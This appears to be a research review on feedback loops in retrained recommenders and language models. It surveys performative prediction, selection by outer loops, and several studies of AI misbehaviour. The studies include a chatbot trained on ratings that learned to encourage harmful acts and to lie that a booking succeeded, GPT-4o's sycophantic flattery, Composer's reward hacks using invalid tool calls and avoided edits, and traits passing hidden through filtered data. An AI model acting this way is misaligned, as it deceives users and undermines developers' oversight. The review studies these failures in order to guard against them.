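When e is 0.5, each round halves the distance to 2, the only value that a round leaves unchanged (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2). For any e from 0 up to but not including 1, the values converge to 1/(1 − e). When e is 1.2, each extra rumor creates demand for 1.2 more, so the values diverge.

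Nothing in this process aims to change readers, because each training run only fits an average. Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal the drift. At the limit of 2, the recommender gives readers exactly as much as they want, but that is twice what they would have wanted without it.

Retraining the recommender less often slows the drift but doesn't change where it ends. If readers respond fully between rounds, a site that retrains every four weeks takes four times as long to reach 1.75 as one that retrains weekly, and both approach 2.

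Retraining less often delays the drift less if readers respond slowly, because their slow response already slows the drift. Suppose that readers start out wanting one rumor a day, that e is 0.5, and that each week they move only 20% of the way toward their new average. After 12 weeks they want 1.72 a day with weekly retraining and 1.65 with retraining every four weeks. To lower the limit, the site would have to stop retraining. If it kept its first trained recommender, which shows one rumor a day, readers would settle at 1.5.

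### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the general theory of such loops. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two kinds of good model.

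A *performatively stable* model has the lowest possible loss on the data that it induces. Retraining on those data returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate faces the data that the candidate itself would induce. In symbols, with L(θ, D) for the average loss of model θ on data D:

Stable: L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′

Optimal: L(θ, D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′, D(θ′)) for every θ′

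Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and their formulas also apply to readers. Suppose that, without any influence, sports fans click on a match report 70% of the time and other readers 30% of the time. The site predicts a click rate of 50% plus some amount for fans, and 50% minus the same amount for everyone else. It then shows the report more prominently to readers with a higher predicted click rate, which raises the fans' actual rate by a fifth of that amount and lowers everyone else's by the same.

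| Model | Predicted rate for fans | Actual rate for fans | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to uninfluenced readers | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though it gets the click rates wrong. Its exaggerated predictions push fans toward always clicking and other readers toward never clicking, which makes individual clicks easier to predict.

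Perdomo and colleagues treat optimality as the goal and stability as a practical approximation to it. But a designer who doesn't want a recommender to steer its readers has reason to prefer the stable model, because the optimal one gets its advantage by changing them. Krueger and colleagues called improving a score this way a form of cheating. Plain retraining doesn't reward it, although selecting among deployed versions by their results could.

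A stable model can still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's influence on the data is weak and the loss meets certain conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples with stronger influence in which retraining can converge to the only stable model, even though that model is the worst one available once its effects on the data are counted.

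### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The loss must curve upward by at least some amount c around its minimum, so that the data single out one best model. The slope of the loss must change by at most b for each unit of change in the model or the data. And a unit of change in the model must move the data distribution by at most e, measured by how far one would have to shift the probability to turn one distribution into the other. Retraining then converges whenever:

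e × b/c < 1

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most the left side. With squared error, b equals c, so the condition for the transfer rumors is that e is below 1.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 1/2 and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained model's prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Similar jumps in the outcome occur wherever people act on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at that threshold.

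Large neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for most commercial recommenders. Even where it applies, convergence takes infinitely many rounds, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that practitioners stop once the updates are small enough. By then the drift has slowed, but it may already be large.

Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about how people respond. Their version of retraining uses all past data instead of only the latest round, then deploys a model picked at random from all those trained so far. In the example that alternated between 0 and 1, the models now gather around 1/2. More generally, they prove that for suitable losses the mixture of models becomes stable, meaning no single model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced. They think this explains why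 common training methods don't cause runaway feedback.

But this kind of stability concerns only how well the learner fits its data, and people can still end up far from where they began. If the page has room for at most ten rumors a day, retraining on the readers with an e of 1.2 raises θ to 10 and keeps it there. This counts as stable because 10 is the closest available fit to readers who now want 13.

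### Policies that change their own environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends the theory to sequences of actions. In its model, deploying a policy changes both the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The learner then finds the best policy for the changed environment and deploys it. If the learner has only logged data, each round is an offline reinforcement learning problem with the previously deployed policy as the behavior policy. That policy's log must therefore contain enough examples of the states and actions that the next policy would visit.

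To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared visit counts for every state and action, with later visits discounted. It keeps the policy from jumping to a completely different behavior after a small change in the environment. Their theorem guarantees convergence if λ is greater than:

12 S^(3/2) × (2e_r + 5S e_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

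S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and e_r and e_p measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions respond to the policy. Stronger responses and longer horizons make convergence harder to guarantee. The bound is far too cautious to use directly. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and an e_r of only 0.01, λ would have to be about 76,000. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with λ that large the penalty would make the reward irrelevant.

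Much smaller penalties worked in their simulation, a gridworld where one agent steered a shared character and other agents could give up some reward to override its moves. With λ at 1, retraining converged when the other agents adjusted smoothly to the first agent's policy, but failed when they switched responses abruptly. When the smoothness of their responses was fixed at a moderate level, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster as λ increased.

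Mandal and colleagues also show how retraining can miss a better policy. In an environment with one state and two actions, A and B, choosing A more often lowers A's reward and raises B's. If a policy chooses A with probability p, A's reward is 1/2 − 0.2p and B's is 1/2 + 0.2p, where 0.2 is an illustrative value. B's reward is higher whenever p is above 0, so retraining switches entirely to B, whose reward then falls back to 1/2. A policy that kept choosing A a quarter of the time would average 0.525 per step, but a learner that treats the current environment as fixed would calculate that choosing A only loses reward.

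Repeated retraining produced no drift in an experiment in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025). The environment had five states and four actions, and the reward for an action equaled the probability with which the deployed policy chose it. Training also gave a bonus for randomness. The first policy chose all four actions equally often, so each had the same reward of 1/4, and the policy was still uniform after 400 rounds of retraining.

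The policy was stable but far from optimal. Ignoring the bonus, it earned 1/4 per step, or 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.95. A policy that always chose the same action in each state would earn 1 per step, or 20 in total. A small change to the policy wouldn't have let the learner escape it. If one action's probability rose slightly in every state, its reward would rise too, but the bonus for randomness would cancel about half of the increase at each retraining.

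Chen and Huang's own algorithm escaped from the uniform policy by making small random changes to it, measuring how well each altered policy did in the environment that it created, and moving in the direction that raised the reward. Each update used 1,000 random directions and tested two policies for each, one on either side of the current policy. This is harmless in a simulation with five states, but on a news site the same procedure would search for the way of changing readers that most increased the reward. Retraining doesn't search like this, so its drift depends on how people happen to respond, and may even lower the reward.

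### Environments that react slowly

These results assume that the environment adjusts fully to each policy before the next round. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment also depend on its own previous condition, as readers' habits do. The paper compares three retraining schedules. In the first, the learner retrains after every round. In the second, it keeps each policy for several rounds and retrains only on data from the last one, when the environment has had time to settle. The third, the paper's new method, also waits, but trains on data from all the rounds since the last retraining, weighting recent rounds more heavily.

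The comparison used a similar gridworld, in which a second agent moved either 15% or 50% of the way toward its new response each round. The two methods that waited retrained every third round. The new method drew about 30%, 33% and 37% of its data from the first, second and third rounds of each cycle. In 20 trials it settled fastest at both response speeds, even though it retrained a third as often as the first schedule. Rank and colleagues attribute this to each update using more data, which reduces noise.

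Settling quickly makes the system predictable sooner, but if the stable policy depends on users having changed, those changes also happen sooner. Waiting between refreshes has a clearer advantage because it lets people observe most of a policy's effect before the next policy builds on it.

### Recommenders trained on their predecessors' logs

The most direct recent evidence on recommenders comes from simulations based on real consumption data. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers from 2018 to 2020 and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm from 2006 to 2008. They tested a range of standard recommenders, retraining each at regular intervals on the simulated users' choices.

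At each choice, a simulated user picked from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the *adoption rate*. Otherwise the user chose independently from a set of candidates, 40% of them popular with everyone, 40% the user's own past favorites and 20% unfamiliar.

The result depended on what was compared. At the end of the simulation, users with higher adoption rates could appear to consume more varied items, while total demand often became more concentrated on popular ones. But when Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, each person's consumption became less varied with every recommender and in both datasets. They therefore call the apparent increase illusory. An earlier version of the work, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), had reported that the feedback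 loop increased individual variety.

The decline in variety is weaker evidence against retraining than it seems. The adoption rate mainly affected the level of variety rather than how it changed over time. If retraining were the main cause, we would expect variety to fall faster among simulated users who followed the recommender more often. The users' independent choices may explain part of the decline, because those choices also favored whatever they had consumed before.

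Experiments on real platforms have also produced conflicting results. According to Barlacchi and colleagues' review, recommendations broadened individual consumption while concentrating total demand in some experiments, and narrowed individual consumption in others. Comparing people with and without recommendations also doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

The evidence is better for each half of the loop separately. The field experiment on X showed that a feed algorithm can change whom people follow, and so what they see later. Brennan and colleagues' study of a commercial recommender found signs that one algorithm's data can alter what another recommends. Neither study followed the process through several rounds of retraining, so the size of e on a real site is uncertain, and so is whether drift would stay small or keep growing. A platform could measure e by retraining one group's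 recommender on that group's own logs, leaving another group's unchanged, and comparing the two over many rounds.

### Keeping some original data

The simplest safeguard is to fix a share of every training set and fill it with data from before the first deployment. With half original data and an e of 0.5, the recommender for transfer rumors becomes:

θ(k+1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 + 0.5 θ(k)) = 1 + 0.25 θ(k)

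The limit falls from 2 to about 1.33. An anchor of this kind can also stop runaway drift. With an e of 1.2, the values approach 2.5 instead of growing forever, and they converge whenever the share of original data is above one-sixth.

When the recommender shows readers 1.33 rumors a day, they want 1 + 0.5 × 1.33, or about 1.67. The anchor has removed two-thirds of the drift in the recommender but only one-third of the drift in its readers. It also leaves readers wanting more rumors than they get, which will look like lost engagement to the site's managers and give them a reason to drop the anchor.

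The original data's share of the training set has to stay fixed. If the site adds each new log to the old ones and trains on everything, that share shrinks every round. The drift is slower, taking about 80 rounds to reach the 1.875 that training on only the latest log reaches in four, but it still approaches 2. Keeping human examples at a constant proportion of the data, as Marks suggests, avoids this dilution.

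Old data also go out of date. Suppose a World Cup raises readers' natural interest from one rumor a day to three, and the recommender has little influence on them, with an e of 0.1. Without an anchor, retraining approaches 3.33, which is close to the correct value of 3. If half of the data come from before the tournament, it approaches 2.11. An anchor is therefore most useful where influence is strong and tastes would otherwise change slowly, but the tastes of a news site's readers may change quickly.

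### Readers outside the loop

A site can get uninfluenced data that are also current by permanently assigning some readers to a policy that never learns. How much this helps depends on how the site uses their records. The table assumes an e of 0.5, with 10% of readers on a fixed policy that leaves their tastes alone:

| Training data | Rumors shown, in the limit | Rumors other readers want |
|---|---|---|
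| Latest log, no safeguard | 2 | 2 |
| Half original data | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| All readers, including the 10% | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Only the 10% | 1 | 1.5 |

Mixing the protected readers' data with everyone else's achieves little, because it makes up only a tenth of the total. Training on the protected readers alone breaks the loop, and the recommender stays at 1 however often the site retrains. The other readers still drift to 1.5, because even an unchanging recommender affects the people it serves, but retraining doesn't compound that effect.

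With this protection, the site learns from only a tenth of its data, and the protected readers get worse recommendations. The fixed policy should also choose partly at random, so that the protected readers' log covers articles such as rumors. As with any frozen collector, the site must keep the protected readers separate from the others.

Randomizing a tenth of each reader's recommendations provides the coverage and the protection against hidden causes described earlier, but it isn't a substitute for protecting a tenth of the readers from the trained recommender. The people responding to the random articles still get the rest of their recommendations from the trained recommender. If the random articles have no influence of their own, training only on responses to them still leads to a limit of 1.82. To prevent drift, a site needs to know what readers would have wanted without its recommender,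 and these responses show only what they want now.

### Resets

Resetting the model's parameters before each run does not stop this kind of drift. In the worked example, every round fits the new average from scratch, but the values still approach 2 because the effects of past recommenders persist in the readers.

Returning to the original policy can help if readers' tastes also return to what they were. With an e of 0.5, a site that went back to showing no rumors in every fourth round would never show more than 1.75 a day, if readers lost their acquired taste during that round. The experiment on X suggests that they may not, because users who left the algorithmic feed kept the accounts they had followed. If readers keep an acquired taste too, the first log after a reset will already reflect it, and the next recommender will start from that taste.

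## When do refreshes restore an incentive to shape later data?

Refreshing the data-collecting policy lets it affect its later training data, but training may still not reward it for doing so. The incentive returns when some process compares policies by results that their own earlier behavior helped produce, and keeps those that did best. The drift described above involves no such comparison, because each round only fits the policy to the latest log.

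The earlier choice between a varied selection and transfer rumors shows the difference. Training that treated each visit as a separate episode favored the varied selection. Suppose, though, that different settings have left the site with two candidate recommenders, one for each approach, and it tries them on separate groups of readers:

| Results that decide the winner | Varied selection | Transfer rumors |
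|---|---|---|
| Monday's clicks | 10 | 8 |
| Tuesday's clicks | 10 | 13 |
| Both days' clicks | 20 | 21 |

If a site counts Tuesday's clicks when it picks a winner, its choice credits the rumors with those clicks, even though no training run did. Such a choice is an *outer loop*, which is any process, automated or human, that selects among learners, settings or checkpoints (saved versions of a model) by their results.

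An outer loop rewards influence only if the candidates affect readers differently, the score includes results from after the effect, and each candidate later serves the readers it influenced. If the site reassigned readers at random every night, the two candidates would share Tuesday's extra clicks, and neither would gain an advantage by producing them.

### Copying the winners

Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, an automated outer loop that trains many learners side by side, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T training steps, it ranks the learners, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to each learner's settings, such as the learning rate. The copies include the learned parameters, so the outer loop can select directly for behavior.

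In one experiment, learners played the prisoner's dilemma against their own past choices, so cooperating gave up reward now to make the next round easier. An outer loop ranked the learners only by their reward on the last step of each interval and copied the higher-ranked ones. In populations of up to 1,000, learners that almost always defected without the outer loop often cooperated when it was added. Shorter intervals increased cooperation because the outer loop acted more often. Larger populations also increased it because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

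It might seem that the outer loop simply looks further ahead than the learners do. But cooperation also appeared at an interval of one step, when the outer loop saw a single reward before each round of copying. The reward table explains how this can happen. A learner that steadily defects with probability p probably behaved the same way one step earlier. The previous action contributes 1/2 − p to its average reward, and the current one contributes −(1 − p)/2, for a total of:

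−p/2

A learner that defects 90% of the time therefore averages −0.45 per step, and one that defects 10% of the time averages −0.05. Within a single learner's training, the previous action's contribution cancels out, as before. But the outer loop compares whole learners, and those that usually cooperate score higher.

Krueger and colleagues work through an example with five learners, no training between copies and an interval of one step. All five cooperate and earn 0. Learner 1 then switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over learner 2. On the next step, learner 2 earns 1/2 because its own previous action was to cooperate, but learner 1 earns −1/2. The outer loop copies learner 2 over learner 1, which changes nothing because both defect. If the same rules continued, both defectors would earn −1/2 on the following step while the others earned 0. The outer loop would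 then replace the defectors with cooperators within a few steps.

The example explains how cooperation survives once it is common. A lone cooperator among steady defectors would earn −1 on its first step while the others earned −1/2, and the outer loop would immediately overwrite it. In the experiments, learners started with different probabilities of defecting, so cooperation did not have to spread from a single learner.

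Optimizing reward over more steps can also produce cooperation. When Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE in an outer loop to maximize total reward over each interval, learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The Q-learning agents described earlier had no outer loop and cooperated through correlation alone, so either mechanism is enough.

The effect isn't limited to reinforcement learning. In another test, a learner predicted two random numbers that each averaged 0, so the best guess for both was 0. Guessing more than 0.5 for the second number added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in that round, but it made the first number exactly 0 in the next round, which removed the error from guessing 0 for it. Learners given ordinary training didn't make this trade, but learners in large populations under the outer loop often did.

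### A recommender under selection

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Readers became more interested in the types of article they were shown, and their loyalty to the site depended on how much they liked the top article. Twenty recommenders, each with its own readers, learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop overwrote the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. It only copied recommenders and did not adjust their settings.

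Over 20 trials, the recommenders under the outer loop became accurate sooner. Their readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. One type of reader typically dominated the site after a few hundred steps.

Some extra shift might come from better predictions alone, because a recommender that accurately predicts what people like will show them more of it. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, those under the outer loop caused less shift than ordinary ones, and above 60% they caused more. This suggests that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that selection reveals. The 60% threshold probably means little for real sites. The researchers designed the simulation to contain these effects, and the pattern held only if the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

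Context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment, greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but had no significant effect on shift in the recommender, where the groups of readers had diverged.

### Tuning offline agents with live tests

Offline training often also has an outer loop, in which someone chooses settings such as the strength of a pessimistic penalty. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that offline algorithms are sensitive to these settings. It also criticized the usual practice of choosing them by running every candidate in the environment, which breaks the offline assumption. Most papers on offline learning avoid the problem by reporting results for the best settings, according to *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023).

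Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, measured how much live tests contribute. They define the *online evaluation budget* as the number of trained policies that a developer can try live before keeping the best. With a budget of one on the hopping robot, conservative Q-learning had an expected return of 1,773 and behavior cloning 1,794. With a budget of 30, conservative Q-learning reached 2,832. Live selection thus raised its expected return by 60% without adding a record to the log. (The data for cloning covered only three settings, the best of which earned 2,179.)

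These tests let the candidates' behavior affect which policy the developer deploys. But they don't reward influencing later data, because the simulated robot resets after every test and a candidate can win only by hopping well.

A news site's readers don't reset, so if the site tries each candidate on its own group of readers for a month and judges it by the last week's clicks, a candidate that changed its readers' tastes in the first three weeks may win. The outer loop can also be slower and less obvious. Suppose a company retrains its recommender monthly in each of twelve countries, using only that country's log, and after a year adopts the settings from the country with the most clicks per reader. Every training run was offline, but the company's choice rewards settings that produced more responsive readers.

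This is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' simulations rather than a measured effect on a real service. Their results also suggest that this kind of selection would be weak, because there are only twelve candidates and a year passes between choices. Ordinary differences between countries might matter more than anything the recommenders did.

Developers can avoid the problem by using only logged data to choose among candidates. Candidates scored on the same log are all evaluated on the same past readers, so none can gain from having influenced its own readers. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that such rankings can be reliable if developers carefully control which algorithm they use and how they estimate values.

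### When users do the selecting

Users can also act as an outer loop by choosing which of a model's answers to share. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people post a language model's good answers online and a developer trains the next model on them. They gave a small model, Qwen3 4B, 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains, used a program to select the correct solutions, trained the next generation on those, and repeated the cycle. The fifth generation solved about three times as many block-stacking and box-pushing problems as the original model, and five times as many Mars rover problems.

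Corrêa and colleagues prove that training only on accepted answers is a special case of REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. This reward is implicit, so its effects may conflict with a developer's safety training without anyone noticing.

The reward in the proof depends on whether someone accepts the present answer, so a model gets no credit for making later problems easier. In the planning experiment, the problems never changed. On the open web, an answer might lead people to want and share more answers like it, and these would then make up an outsized share of the next model's training data. Sharing could therefore favor answers that influence people, even though no training run optimizes for anything beyond its own round, but the experiment provides no evidence about this.

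### Simulated users with a thumbs-up button

Some developers want to train chatbots directly on users' ratings, which are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies. Training then made replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and replies from the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated model collected the next round's data.

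Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to drink or steal. When a ticket booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. In one test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to identify them from their profiles while behaving normally with everyone else.

All of this is reward hacking within a conversation. Conversations lasted one or two turns and began from descriptions written in advance, so no change in a simulated user could carry over to a later round. The model came closest to lasting influence when it persuaded hesitant users to try something harmful. They enjoyed it and rated the model more highly later in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues call these behaviors "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users.

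Refreshing still mattered because the original model almost never gave the most harmful replies, so a log of its conversations would contain few examples to reinforce. With each refresh, training started from slightly more harmful replies, and the behavior became more extreme over the rounds. A refresh can therefore make reward hacking worse without giving the model an incentive to shape its later data.

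A reply that makes a returning user more dependent on a chatbot could improve the chatbot's ratings for months. Training on separate conversations would not reward the reply for this, but choosing checkpoints by returning users' ratings would. Williams and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest reward, as they expect developers to do, but their users started afresh each time, so that choice could reward only feedback gaming. They also tried optimizing over as many as ten steps, but training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

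### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

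The release decision, an outer loop around training, then failed to stop the problem. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. But the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and the company launched it largely for that reason. The A/B test favored the same agreeable replies that training had.

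There is no evidence in this account that the update did well by changing users so that they would be easier to please later. They may simply have liked the flattery at the time. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Judging versions by long-term results would address that complaint, but it could also reveal the incentive that short tests hide. If a company gives each version its own users for six months and keeps the version that gets the most use, it rewards both usefulness and dependence. A safer long test would measure something that dependence doesn't improve, such as whether people's decisions turned out well.

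### Coding assistants retrained on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, refreshes its models far more often. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

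0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

Programmers who get used to the tool might start writing code that is easier for it to complete, which would raise its later rewards. This incentive exists, but the simplified reward hides it by scoring each suggestion separately. The full reward also gives some credit for suggestions that may follow the current one. The report doesn't mention changes in programmers' habits.

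*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and the training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. In one of the two reward hacks reported, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it would probably fail. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. An attempt with valid calls then averages −0.6, while an invalid call has no penalty. Training lowered the probability of the failed attempts it kept, which probably made invalid calls more common even though they were discarded.

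Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward to fix this after monitoring showed the editing rate falling. It fixed the earlier problem with broken calls by counting them as failures.

The broken calls removed Composer's failures from its training data, but Composer benefited by escaping a penalty in the same interaction. Neither hack needed users to change or a later round to become easier. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes hacks harder to get away with, because users who want to get work done will notice them. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less so for gradual changes in users' habits, since users who have adapted to an assistant may be satisfied with it.

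Cursor's checks differ in whether they could reward influence on users. Each checkpoint has to pass fixed test suites before release, and changes in users' behavior can't improve those results. The company also runs A/B tests, one of which showed 2.28% more of the agent's edits surviving in users' code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Such a test could favor influence on users only if each version kept the same users long enough for their habits to change. A model replaced every five hours has little time to change them, and each checkpoint competes mainly with its predecessor rather than with many alternatives.

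Two of Cursor's plans could strengthen the incentive. The company expects agents to work on longer tasks, with feedback on the finished result, so training would reinforce actions based on more distant consequences. It is also exploring versions of its model for particular organizations. A version trained on one organization's work would keep interacting with the people it had influenced. If Cursor also copied the most successful versions elsewhere, the process would resemble population-based training. This too is inference, since the report doesn't say that either practice is in use.

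### Traits that pass through filtered data

Selection has a cumulative effect only if the selected models pass on their traits. Population-based training does this by copying parameters. A company might instead train each new model on its predecessor's outputs after filtering out anything undesirable. But in 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can get through such a filter, an effect they called *subliminal learning*.

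*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but correctly formatted numbers and train a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before this training. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with code and written reasoning, but generally only if the teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved very similarly.

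A short calculation suggests why the shared base matters. Let d be the small change in parameters that turned the base model into the teacher, and let J be a matrix that measures how the model's outputs respond to its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If the student starts from the same base and takes a small step to reduce its squared error in copying those outputs, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

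d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

This can't be negative, so copying the teacher on any subject moves the student toward the teacher's parameters, or at least not away from them. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for small steps. The calculation doesn't show how much of a trait will transfer, and it doesn't apply to a student with a different base.

In practice the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which adds a small trained adjustment to a model's frozen weights, and not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that opens a conversation. In one test, a student's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with an empty one.

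*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of student models. Each student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on number sequences from the previous generation. The first teachers always mentioned owls when asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three lineages because much of their teachers' output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

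With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its internal activity differed from the base model's in the direction associated with the trait. Adding this difference to the base model's activity made the base model mention owls in 18.9% of answers, also with an empty prompt. A behavioral test can therefore miss an inherited trait. It can also miss a trait that changes form, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favorite color sometimes raised a student's preference for a related color more than for the same color.

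Subliminal learning could preserve traits that an outer loop has selected, although it gives the teacher no incentive to shape the student, because the teacher gains nothing when a student resembles it. Suppose user tests favored a chatbot that made people dependent. A successor with the same base model, trained on that chatbot's outputs, might inherit the tendency even if every manipulative conversation were removed. This remains a conjecture, because the experiments described here mostly involve harmless preferences. A frozen collector could pass on its traits to a learner in the same way, even though the learner can't affect the collector.

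Inherited traits usually don't grow stronger by themselves. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each generation on unfiltered text written by the previous one. When every generation restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or stayed level. In one set of 270 runs on generated documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12.

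Traits grew reliably when Roe and colleagues carried the weights forward and trained each generation to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented this growth. But resetting a news site's recommender doesn't remove the tastes its readers have acquired.
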